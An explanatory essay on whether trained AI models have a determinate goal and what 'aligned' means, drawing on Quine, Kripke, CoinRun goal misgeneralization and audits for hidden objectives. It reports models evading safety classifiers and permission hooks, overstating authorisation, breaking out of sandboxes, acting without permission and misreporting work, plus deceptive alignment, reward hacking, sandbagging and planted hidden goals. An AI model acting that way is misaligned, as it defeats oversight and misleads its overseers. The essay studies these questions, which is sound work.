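# Unknown or unsettled: whether an AI system has a determinate goal, and what that means for calling it aligned

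## What does it mean to say that a trained model has a goal, or that it is aligned?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue aims their designers would accept. Companies also call new models "aligned" or report on their "misalignment". Taken literally, these are claims about a model's goal, but nobody writes a goal into a modern AI model. A programmer who builds a chess engine by hand can point to the line of code that scores a position, and that line is a fair candidate for the engine's goal. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, has no comparable line of code.

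### Training without a written goal

A language model is a neural network, an enormous formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a computer runs the network over a huge body of text and compares its probabilities with the text that actually came next. For each parameter, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would have made the error larger or smaller, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, enough times produces a network that continues almost any text competently.

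A second phase turns the text-continuer into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes this post-training as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour accords with a document of values, Claude's constitution. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.) Much post-training in the industry is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and a grader, which may be a human rater, another model or a test program, gives the answer a number *R*, the reward. In its simplest form the adjustment is then

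change in θ = η · *R* · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where θ stands for the parameters, η for a small step size and *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability the model gave to that answer. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the answer more probable. A positive reward moves them that way and a negative one moves them back.

The reward enters this formula only as a number. A rater may give the same answer to the same prompt a 1 because it helped, because it flattered, or because a sloppy check let it through, and the parameters change in the same way each time. The formula strengthens whatever in the network made the answer likely, and the engineers do not see what that was. It does not insert a description of the reward into the network.

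### Why people attribute goals anyway

A description of the result in numbers alone, with no mention of goals, would be useless for most of what people want to know, including what the model will do next.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of some well-known arguments that AI will seize power, explains the predictive use with a rat trained to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. Experimenters then put the rat six steps away and sound the note again. Someone who has recorded only the rat's movements might expect it to take three steps and press down where there is no lever. Someone who thinks the rat is after food expects it to take six steps and press the lever, and is already treating it as an agent with a goal.

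The essay names two conditions under which treating a system as having a goal is useful. First, the system must be internally coherent, meaning that its parts push towards the same end within a given range of situations. An ant infected with a certain parasite doesn't meet this condition. It forages for its colony by day and climbs a blade of grass at night, where a grazing animal will eat it, so no single goal predicts both behaviours. Second, the system must be behaviourally flexible, meaning that it can get round obstacles. A cactus lacks this flexibility, since it grows spines to deter herbivores even in a greenhouse that has none. The essay argues that language models come out of training with a good measure of both properties, and that "helping the user" is a natural first guess at what their parts jointly push towards.

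Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn a similar idea into a number. They represent a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step or outcome, and they call a system's way of choosing actions its policy. There are two ways to come by a policy. One can draw it blindly from all possible policies, or one can draw a reward function at random and then compute a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that function. In one version of their measure, the goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

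*G*(π₀) = *P*(π₀ | random reward function, then a near-optimal policy) / *P*(π₀ | random policy)

A high ratio means that π₀ looks like the product of optimisation rather than chance. In small environments with ten states and four actions per state, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell optimised policies from random ones, and the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in a state or moved on. They also obtained preliminary results on a small language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. The ratio does not show which reward function a policy was optimised for. The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which it summarises as the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Goal realists, who take a goal to be a real inner state that explains behaviour, would reject that starting point.

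We use goals to explain behavior as well as to predict it. Suppose an assistant asks for a missing file, then searches for it, then offers to work without it. Saying that it was trying to finish the user's report explains how these actions are connected, which a log of its outputs does not.

People also use claims about a model's goals to assign blame, which can have political consequences. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back, according to thezvi. Fixing the setup would remove the cause if the setup was at fault, but not if the model's goal was.

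### Objective, task and goal

"The model's goal" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. The trained objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the error in predicting text or the reward from a grader. It is part of the developer's training code, and the finished model can run without it. An instructed task is what somebody asks for in a prompt, such as translating a letter or finding a bug, and it changes with each conversation. A goal of the model's own, if there is one, is what the model steers towards across conversations, and it shapes how the model treats its instructions, among other things. Similarly, an employee told to file the accounts has that task whether the employee cares about the firm, the boss's good opinion or the bonus.

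Anthropic relies on this distinction in the Mythos 5.1 card. Internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases launching subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. These events made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says they were "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". That may well describe the episodes correctly, but it does not explain what disposes the model to complete tasks by such means. A model could do so because completed tasks had earned high scores.

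### Three goals that fit one record

Consider an invented assistant model with an ordinary history. It answers questions, edits documents and writes code. Throughout its training, the answers that helped users were also the ones that users liked and the ones that the grader scored highly. At least three goal attributions fit its conduct (a goal attribution is a statement that a system has a particular goal, used to explain or predict what it does):

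- H: the model's goal is to help the user.
- A: its goal is to win the user's approval.
- S: its goal is to score well with the grader.

The three lead to different behavior in situations that this training never contained. Suppose a user shows the model a business plan with a fatal flaw and clearly hopes for praise. Under H the model points out the flaw, while under A it says something nice about the plan. Now suppose another user asks for a program, and the automatic test that will grade it contains a mistake, so only a wrong program passes. Under S the model writes the wrong program. Under H it writes the right one and mentions the faulty test. Under A it writes whatever will please the user, who may never see the test.

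Real training is less tidy, which may favour A or S. Ajeya Cotra's argument, as retold in *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, begins with the predictable biases of human raters, who sometimes mark down an honest answer and reward a dishonest one. Her imagined model, Alex, is capable enough to work out which actions will score best, and training reinforces it for choosing them. Alex ends up with the goal of maximising reward, which is close to S. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* questions this account because it assumes that training will by default produce systems that form preferences over long-run outcomes and plan to achieve them. Even so, the essay includes both H and something like S as descriptions of a trained language model.

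Developers also watch for signs of S. Anthropic's review of training data for Mythos 5.1 has a section on "verbalized grader awareness" and another on reward hacking, which is earning reward in ways the designers did not intend.

### Two senses of "aligned"

Here, a model is aligned if its goal is one its designers would accept, within a stated tolerance. The tolerance is needed because no trained system will match its designers' wishes exactly. The assistant's designers might accept a goal of helping the user that gives slightly too much weight to caution, but reject one that ranks being liked above being right. They must state the tolerance beforehand, or they could stretch it to cover whatever they find. In the running example, assume the designers accept H and reject A and S. The assistant is then aligned if its goal is H and misaligned if its goal is A or S, though its record in training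 is the same in each case.

Many people use "aligned" to describe only how a model behaves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the model as "broadly well-aligned", "with low rates of undesirable behavior". In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the evidence of alignment is a score on an automated audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. A claim of this kind doesn't require the model to have a goal, because it rests on counting bad actions and comparing the count with the previous model's.

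The best-known worry in the field concerns a model that is aligned in one of these senses but not the other. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that training may well produce "deceptively aligned" models. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* defines such a model as one that behaves well in the short term purely as a means to a misaligned long-term goal. The model would pass if judged by its conduct in training, but its goal makes it dangerous. A safety argument based only on conduct therefore has to explain why that conduct will continue.

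### What developers assert

Published assurances use both senses, often in one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Three weeks earlier, Anthropic explained in the Mythos 5.1 card that it had raised its rating from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

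A rating of this kind does not by itself describe a model's goals, because a model with a bad goal and no means of acting on it might still earn a low rating. The argument for the rating in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims about how well the models can act covertly, how much harm their known faults could do and how far safeguards would limit the damage. One claim in the argument does concern the models themselves: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, on how it trained these models, and on its alignment assessment. Calling severe misalignment "unknown" assumes that a model either has it or lacks it, whether or not anyone has found it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is more direct, with a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned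 goals".

Outside evaluators do not always check claims about a model's alignment. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested Opus 5.5 before release for its effect on AI research, but said its summary did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties (METR, 2026).

The most recent rating, from November, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It is again low, and the conduct it is based on has improved a good deal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The new models also voiced suspicion that they were being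 evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The low figure could come from a model whose goal is to respect its limits, or from one whose goal is to score well and which has detected the test.

The rating also depends on earlier ratings. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic states in the new card only what has changed since the last assessment. Anthropic concedes that greater capability makes its alignment assessment weaker support for the claim about unknown misalignment, but holds that there was more evidence than the conclusion needed. Thezvi tentatively agrees with "low", but fears that if each small change is dismissed, people could keep relying on the argument after they should have stopped believing it.

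OpenAI's most prominent recent statement, by contrast, concerned conduct. In late September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and explained why to the *Wall Street Journal*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done. Mint defines alignment as the degree to which a system acts on human intent, which is the conduct sense. The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Jain told the *Journal*,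 according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, that persistence and staying within bounds are difficult to balance.

None of these reasons mentions a goal, and OpenAI did not need one to withhold the model. But a goal could explain the faults, and more than one fits. Under A, we would expect the model to overstate how much work it had finished. We would expect the same under S if the grader relied on the model's own reports. A clumsy form of H, in which the model is too eager to get the user's job done, would explain why it failed to ask permission. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression. Suppose it learns everything about the training data, the parameters and the model's behaviour in every test it can devise, and H, A and S all still fit. Does the model then have a goal that could make a claim of alignment true or false? If not, what use is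 the claim?

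## How does an unsettled goal differ from an unknown one?

An AI system's goal is unknown if the facts determine what it is but nobody has discovered it, perhaps because nobody can. The goal is unsettled if no fact of any kind makes one attribution of a goal the correct one. A developer can easily mistake one case for the other, because in both, several goals fit everything the developer has seen. More research might uncover an unknown goal, but it can't uncover an unsettled one because there is no single correct answer to find.

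### Fitting the evidence and fitting the facts

Call the evidence E. For the invented assistant with the candidate goals H, A and S, E might be its training record and the results of a few hundred tests. Call the totality of facts P. It includes every disposition of the model, meaning what the model would do in each situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. It also includes the parameters, the training history and the surroundings in which people use the model. Besides the facts there are principles that govern goal talk, for instance that a system with a goal tends to do what it takes to be the means to that goal. The two claims are then:

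- Underdetermination: E, together with those principles, is compatible with H and also with S.
- Unsettledness: P, together with those principles, is compatible with H and also with S.

E is part of P, so any question that P leaves open is also left open by E. The reverse inference needs a further premise, that P contains nothing relevant to the model's goal beyond what is in E. If that is true and E excludes neither H nor S, then P excludes neither. Without the premise, the inference fails in ordinary cases. For example, the assistant's training record fits both H and S, but P also includes what the assistant would write if the automatic test contained a mistake. A model that would write the correct program in that case, and lose marks for it, fits S poorly.

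Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives underdetermination a mathematical form. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model's alignment, and let D stand for any set of data that a given round of tests could produce. The tests cannot separate the hypotheses if

Pr(D | θ) = Pr(D | θ′) for every D.

A hypothesis is verifiable under those tests only if it has no rival for which this equation holds. Rivals are easy to construct when a model's behaviour depends on a signal that tends to accompany tests, a dependence Santos-Grueiro calls evaluation awareness. A model that always helps users would produce the same test data as one that helps them when it detects a test and cuts corners otherwise. Santos-Grueiro rightly calls this notion of verifiability "strictly epistemic", because the two models would act differently outside the tests, so P separates them even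 though E does not.

### Quine and Chomsky

The philosopher W. V. Quine made the distinction famous by applying it to translation. He imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator points at things and finds that the speaker assents to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. But an undetached part of a rabbit is present at all those times too. The translator could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to favour the whole rabbit, but the phrase the translator takes for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's conclusion as constitutive rather than epistemological. He meant that there is no fact about which translation is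 right, not that the right one is hard to find.

In 1968 the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no worse off than any science. Every theory has rivals that fit the same data, yet nobody infers that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had "missed" the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy.

Quine set out his reasons more fully in "On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation" (1970). He grants Chomsky that rival physical theories can fit all possible observations. Suppose we adopt one of them, theory A, by ordinary scientific methods, and then count the physical facts as fixed, including those no observation could have confirmed. Two translators who both accept A translate a foreigner's physics, and they match the foreigner's observation reports to their own in the same way. One concludes that the foreigner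 believes A, and the other that the foreigner believes B, an odd theory with the same observable consequences. Nothing in the physics the translators agree on makes either of them right. Quine wrote that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even … the whole truth about nature".

*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains the difference using two accounts that contradict each other but are compatible with the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some arrangement of the world's fundamental physical states would fit one and not the other, because the actual arrangement can then make one of them false. The choice is indeterminate if both accounts fit all the same arrangements. In Quine's view, Chomsky's examples of tables and trees are cases of underdetermination, while translation is indeterminate.

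Whether Quine was right about translation depends on what he counted as relevant facts. He held that there is nothing in linguistic meaning "beyond what is to be gleaned from overt behavior". According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), he took a claim about what a word refers to as claiming only that some mapping between vocabularies fits all the observable behaviour. This is the extra premise, applied to language. Robert Kirk objected in 1986 that the argument from rival physical theories needs this premise. Someone who grants that the only facts about translation are facts about matching observation reports has already accepted that translation is indeterminate, so the rival theories add nothing. An opponent who rejects the premise can point to facts about the speaker's brain, or to the causal links between words and things.

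For a trained model, the corresponding premise is that only facts about its behaviour are relevant to its goal. Goal reductionists, who hold that talk of goals only summarises patterns in behaviour, accept this premise. Goal realists reject it, and they have more evidence to cite than Quine's critics did, since the developer has a record of every parameter. Even on Quine's premise, little might be left unsettled. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that the indeterminacy of translation comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

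### Kripke's omniscient observer

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains an argument for unsettledness that does not limit the facts to behaviour. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

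Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition, and if you meant quus, you should now answer 5. So far, the finite record of your sums underdetermines which function you meant. Kripke then introduces an observer who knows everything, including everything in your mind. The sceptic claims that even this observer would find no fact that made "plus" mean addition. Because the observer already knows everything, missing knowledge can't explain why any question remains open.

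The obvious reply is that you were disposed to answer 125 and not 5, and that this is a fact. Kripke answered that a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add. He also answered that people are disposed to make mistakes, so a list of what you would say is not an account of what you ought to say, given what you mean. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models and respond to the same reply by asking how you know that you have a plus disposition rather than a quus disposition. That is a weaker answer, because it concerns knowledge, and an omniscient observer would know which disposition you have. Their own experiment illustrates this. Models that added almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training collapsed on longer ones. Nobody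 could have predicted this from the shorter sums alone, but the limit was already there in the models' dispositions.

Kripke's point about mistakes applies more directly to goals. Suppose the assistant is helpful on everything except tax, where it often gives bad advice. It could be described as having goal H and being poor at tax, or as having the goal of helping with everything except tax and misleading people there. Even a complete list of what the assistant would say about tax does not determine whether the bad advice counts as failure or success. The model's parameters might, if they show that it computes the right figure and then suppresses it.

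Kripke's own solution was that an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. If something similar holds for goals, the facts that determine a model's goal lie partly outside the model, which is one reason to include its surroundings in P. Barman and colleagues point out that a model is tested against a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgments about a fixed set of cases, rather than by a community that continues to correct it.

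### Unsettled words and an unsettled world

*On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, describes an indeterminate question as one that is "unsettled, not merely epistemically, but metaphysically". Its example is the number of clouds in the sky. The distribution of water droplets seems to settle that there are some clouds but not how many, plausibly because nobody has defined the word "cloud" well enough for counting.

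The same thing can happen with the word "goal". Imagine that researchers understand the assistant completely and find two mechanisms in it. One ranks draft answers by how useful they would be, and the other vetoes a draft if the user would be badly upset by it. The veto changes one answer in fifty. Is the assistant's goal H, with an exception, or some mixture of H and A? The researchers have nothing left to discover. What they lack is a rule for how much of a system's conduct something must govern before it counts as the system's goal. That is semantic indecision, and they could end it by adopting a rule. (Epistemicists, who hold that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can locate, would say that the answer was merely unknown.)

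Worldly indeterminacy would remain even if every word were exact. Suppose a developer stipulates that a model's goal is H if it would point out the flaw in a certain business plan on its first reading, and A if it would praise the plan. Nobody ever shows it the plan. The model chooses its words at random according to the probabilities it has computed, using random numbers from radioactive decay, which on a common understanding of physics nothing determines in advance. If each reply had a probability of one half, no fact seems to settle which one the model would have given, even though the definition is exact. One could instead describe the goal as an even mixture of H and A, but that would not settle which of the two it is under the original definition. Philosophers have built formal theories of worldly indeterminacy, though many doubt that it exists. The 2003 dissertation tries to explain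 several apparent cases without it, including claims about what would have happened.

### A test in four steps

One can tell these conditions apart for a particular pair of goal attributions by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

1. Would another experiment that someone could actually run decide between them?
2. Would complete knowledge of the system's dispositions decide, including what it would do in situations that nobody can or should create?
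3. Would complete knowledge of its inner workings decide, together with its training history and surroundings?
4. Would a decision about the word "goal" decide?

If the answer at any of the first three steps is yes, the goal was only unknown. If the first yes comes at the fourth step, the goal is unsettled because of semantic indecision. If all four answers are no, the remaining explanation is worldly indeterminacy.

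The second and third steps require knowledge that nobody has, so in practice people have to argue about the answers. The results of present methods don't show what complete knowledge would settle. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current techniques for finding states like beliefs and desires inside language models are too fragile to give researchers the results they need. If so, the third step can't be carried out yet, but the parameters may still contain the answer. People also disagree about whether the third step can ever help once the second has failed. Goal realists expect that it can. Goal reductionists deny this, as would Daniel Dennett on many readings.

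In the fourth step, a decision about what "goal" means counts only if ordinary usage already permitted both meanings. Otherwise, anyone could make the question go away by redefining the word. For example, a developer who defined a model's goal as whatever its marketing materials say would settle nothing about the model, because that isn't something "goal" ordinarily means.

### The CoinRun agent

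Most of the facts are available in the case of CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2018. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent, and only collecting the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. Two goals fit the result equally well: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed the coin at random locations, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

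The bare success rate would have been a poor guide to this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. That sounds like partial success, until one compares it with a baseline that paid no attention to the coin and picked at random among three ways of moving right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time. The researchers thought the difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also watched it play. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. (The paper comes from a company, Aligned AI, and goes on to promote the company's own training method, but the figures for the ordinary agent don't depend on that.)

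The first step therefore gives a yes for the choice between "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end", because the agent's goal was unknown and moving the coin was enough to rule out one candidate. Changing the training levels produces a different agent, so the results of doing that don't show what the original agent's goal was. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalisation improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that handled coins anywhere.

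A finer question is whether that agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish these goals, because an agent with either one would run past the coin and end up at the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. That favours "move right", again at the first step.

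The agent has two trained parts. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training uses those estimates to improve the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the agent met the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just to the left of it, where the coin had usually been in training. So the critic gave the wall a high value, while the actor ran through it. Further play cannot settle what the goal of the agent as a whole was.

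If "goal" means what steers the agent's present behaviour, the answer is "move right", because the critic plays no part in choosing moves once training has stopped. If it means the standard by which the agent would go on correcting itself, the answer is closer to "reach the wall". Knowing more about either part would not give us a reason to prefer one of these meanings. The fourth step is the first at which the answer to this question is yes, and a simple way to settle it is to say which part one is talking about.

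An AI system's goal is unsettled only if the different goals attributed to it actually conflict. Langosco's team gave the agent 10 points for a coin, while Armstrong's gave it 1. An agent that maximises one of these rewards behaves in every possible situation like an agent that maximises the other, so no experiment could show which it was maximising. This does not make the agent's goal unsettled, because the two reward functions rank all outcomes in the same order and so express one goal in different units.

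### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a sweeping conclusion about language models from cases like Kripke's and from a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

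Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, describes a goal that fits this pattern. A model may have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both functions fit all the data from before that date. Researchers can test only a tiny share of the countless situations users can put a model into, and their tests do not include real power over humanity. Arvan argues that research on a network's inner workings has the same limit, because infinitely many misaligned functions will fit any body of data. He concludes that "we can never know" whether a model has learned one of them until it misbehaves, and that safe, aligned language models can never be achieved.

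His date has since passed without any model holding power over humanity, which rules out that function, but he could pick another date. A more serious problem is that his two conclusions are not equivalent. His premises are about evidence, so they support at most the conclusion about knowledge. A model that would lie if it gained power has different dispositions from one that would not. No responsible experimenter could create that situation, so the answer at the first step of the test is no, but at the second it is yes. A network with fixed parameters must also contain something that makes its answers depend on having power, whether or not anyone finds it. The goal here is unknown, and a model may be aligned even if nobody can tell whether it is.

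Arvan also holds that, however much evidence we have, misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment because there are so many more misaligned functions. But the number of functions does not determine their probabilities. Under the usual rule for inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour, given by Langosco and colleagues, the probability of an objective after seeing the behaviour is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicts the behaviour. If two objectives predict the behaviour equally well, their relative odds do not change. Infinitely many rivals also cannot all have the same positive prior probability, because the total would exceed 1. One could instead give "tell the truth" a probability of 1/2 and its infinitely many time-limited rivals 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2.

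Whether plain truth-telling deserves a probability near 1/2 depends on which goals training tends to produce. Langosco's team expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn, which counts against a goal containing an arbitrary date. This offers only limited reassurance, because the easier goal in CoinRun was the wrong one.

Arvan could instead accept Kripke's argument in full and claim that no fact about the network, however deep, determines which function the model has learned. This would be a claim about unsettled goals, and it would not depend on what researchers can test. But the Scientific American article warns that models may learn "misaligned" interpretations of their goals and hide them from us. If Kripke's argument holds in full, no fact could make a misaligned interpretation the model's own, any more than an aligned one.

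## What speaks for there being a fact about a model's goal that we have not found?

A warning that a model may be hiding its real goal makes sense only if the model has one. Goal realists hold that it can, and one can state their case as an argument with three premises:

1. Inner states of a trained model cause its behaviour.
2. Some of those states work as objectives.
3. A state can work as an objective even if nobody has detected it.

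If all three are true, it is possible for a model's goal to be a fact that nobody has found. To apply this to the invented assistant, one would also have to show that the assistant contains such a state and that the state fits one of H, A and S better than the other two.

### What the premises need

The realist needs an inner state that researchers can pick out and change, so that one kind of behaviour changes with it. Showing that inner states cause behaviour is not enough, since any network computes its output from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more specific intervention. The researchers fitted two language models, Mistral and Qwen, with small add-on sets of parameters that made them promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, Ptolemy's epicycles, or the Flying Spaghetti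 Monster. They then searched the activations for recurring patterns, called features, and found some that were most active on phrases like "signature mousse cakes". Suppressing the features cut the rate at which the planted objectives showed up from 1.000 to 0.000, averaged over both models and all three objectives. Suppressing them only while the model processed the prompt had no effect.

But finding a feature for mousse doesn't show that the model has an objective. The model might be trying to promote the dessert, or it might just have a habit of mentioning it, and suppressing the feature would stop the mentions in either case.

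To work as an objective, a state has to set a standard that the rest of the system serves. This is easy to check in a hand-written chess engine. If you change the line that scores positions so that it rewards losing pieces, and leave the search alone, the engine will lose its pieces as skilfully as it used to protect them. The comparable result for a language model would be that changing one state makes it pursue a different end, with its skills intact and by whatever means the situation offers. The mousse experiment removed a behaviour without redirecting it. Goal reductionists such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the idea of a separate inner objective. The CoinRun agent is awkward for both camps, because it contained a part that scored situations, but that part did not affect the agent's moves once training was over.

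An objective can exist undetected only if its role in the system makes it an objective, whether or not anyone knows about it. Even an interpretationist can accept a version of this view, since the best interpretation of a model may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers can also test fairly directly whether an objective can go undetected, by training a model to have one and not to reveal it, then asking people who don't know what it is to look for it.

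### Searching for planted objectives

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that later ones build on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's subject as a reward-hacking model that the researchers trained to conceal its objective. That objective is closely related to S. Four teams that did not know the objective searched for it with auditing tools, and three found it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the teams' task as uncovering 52 hidden biases of reward models, the networks that grade answers during training, and notes that tens of hours of work did not guarantee success. The model presumably had the objective even though one team failed to find it.

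In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent attempted the same challenge. It could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's inner workings. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Anthropic had also used this challenge to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success, which suggests that it helps to look at more than a model's behaviour.

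How easily an investigator finds a hidden behaviour depends a great deal on how the model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions combined two ways of teaching the behaviour, through sample conversations or documents describing it, with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. Across all tools, it succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs for the easiest training combination and 22.2% for the hardest, though both covered the same 14 behaviours.

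One of these models had learned to express scepticism whenever a specific law on AI came up. The investigator detected this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 15 of 16 when it also had a tool that generated many opening phrases for the model to continue. The model was the same in both cases, so the low figure reflects the investigator's tools, which is the kind of result a realist would expect.

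Kocher and colleagues instead compare a model before and after its extra training, recording which words have become more probable even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases.

Other audits have ranged from complete success to near-total failure. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human auditor working with an AI agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two benign ones. The agent alone found only one of the saboteurs, though none had been trained in concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified one correctly at first, wrongly flagging all three benign models, and two correctly after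 further work.

### How do researchers know what they planted?

Each of these experiments needs an answer key, usually a sentence that the researchers wrote before training. They then check whether the trained model fits that sentence, using much the same methods as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios, had a language model score the responses from 0 to 10 for the intended behaviour, and counted scores of 5 or more. They also treated models' confessions, made before the models learned not to confess, as evidence that the training had succeeded. Someone who doubts that behaviour and self-description can settle what a model's goal is has no reason to trust an answer key that rests on both. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda have raised a related difficulty about deception detectors.

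Confessions are an especially weak check. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave an AI auditor 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model in which nobody had planted a hidden goal. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor concluded in only 8% of trials that nothing was hidden. It usually reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which the model had made up. Under two less demanding sets of instructions, the auditor still reported a hidden goal about half the time.

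A realist can reply that the researchers know the training history, which the auditors don't. In AuditBench, each model taught from documents was trained on 40,000 of them describing a single behaviour, and all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than an untrained copy did. This is good evidence that training had roughly the intended effect, but weaker evidence for the exact wording of the key. The people who trained the CoinRun agent also knew exactly what they had rewarded, and were wrong about what it would pursue.

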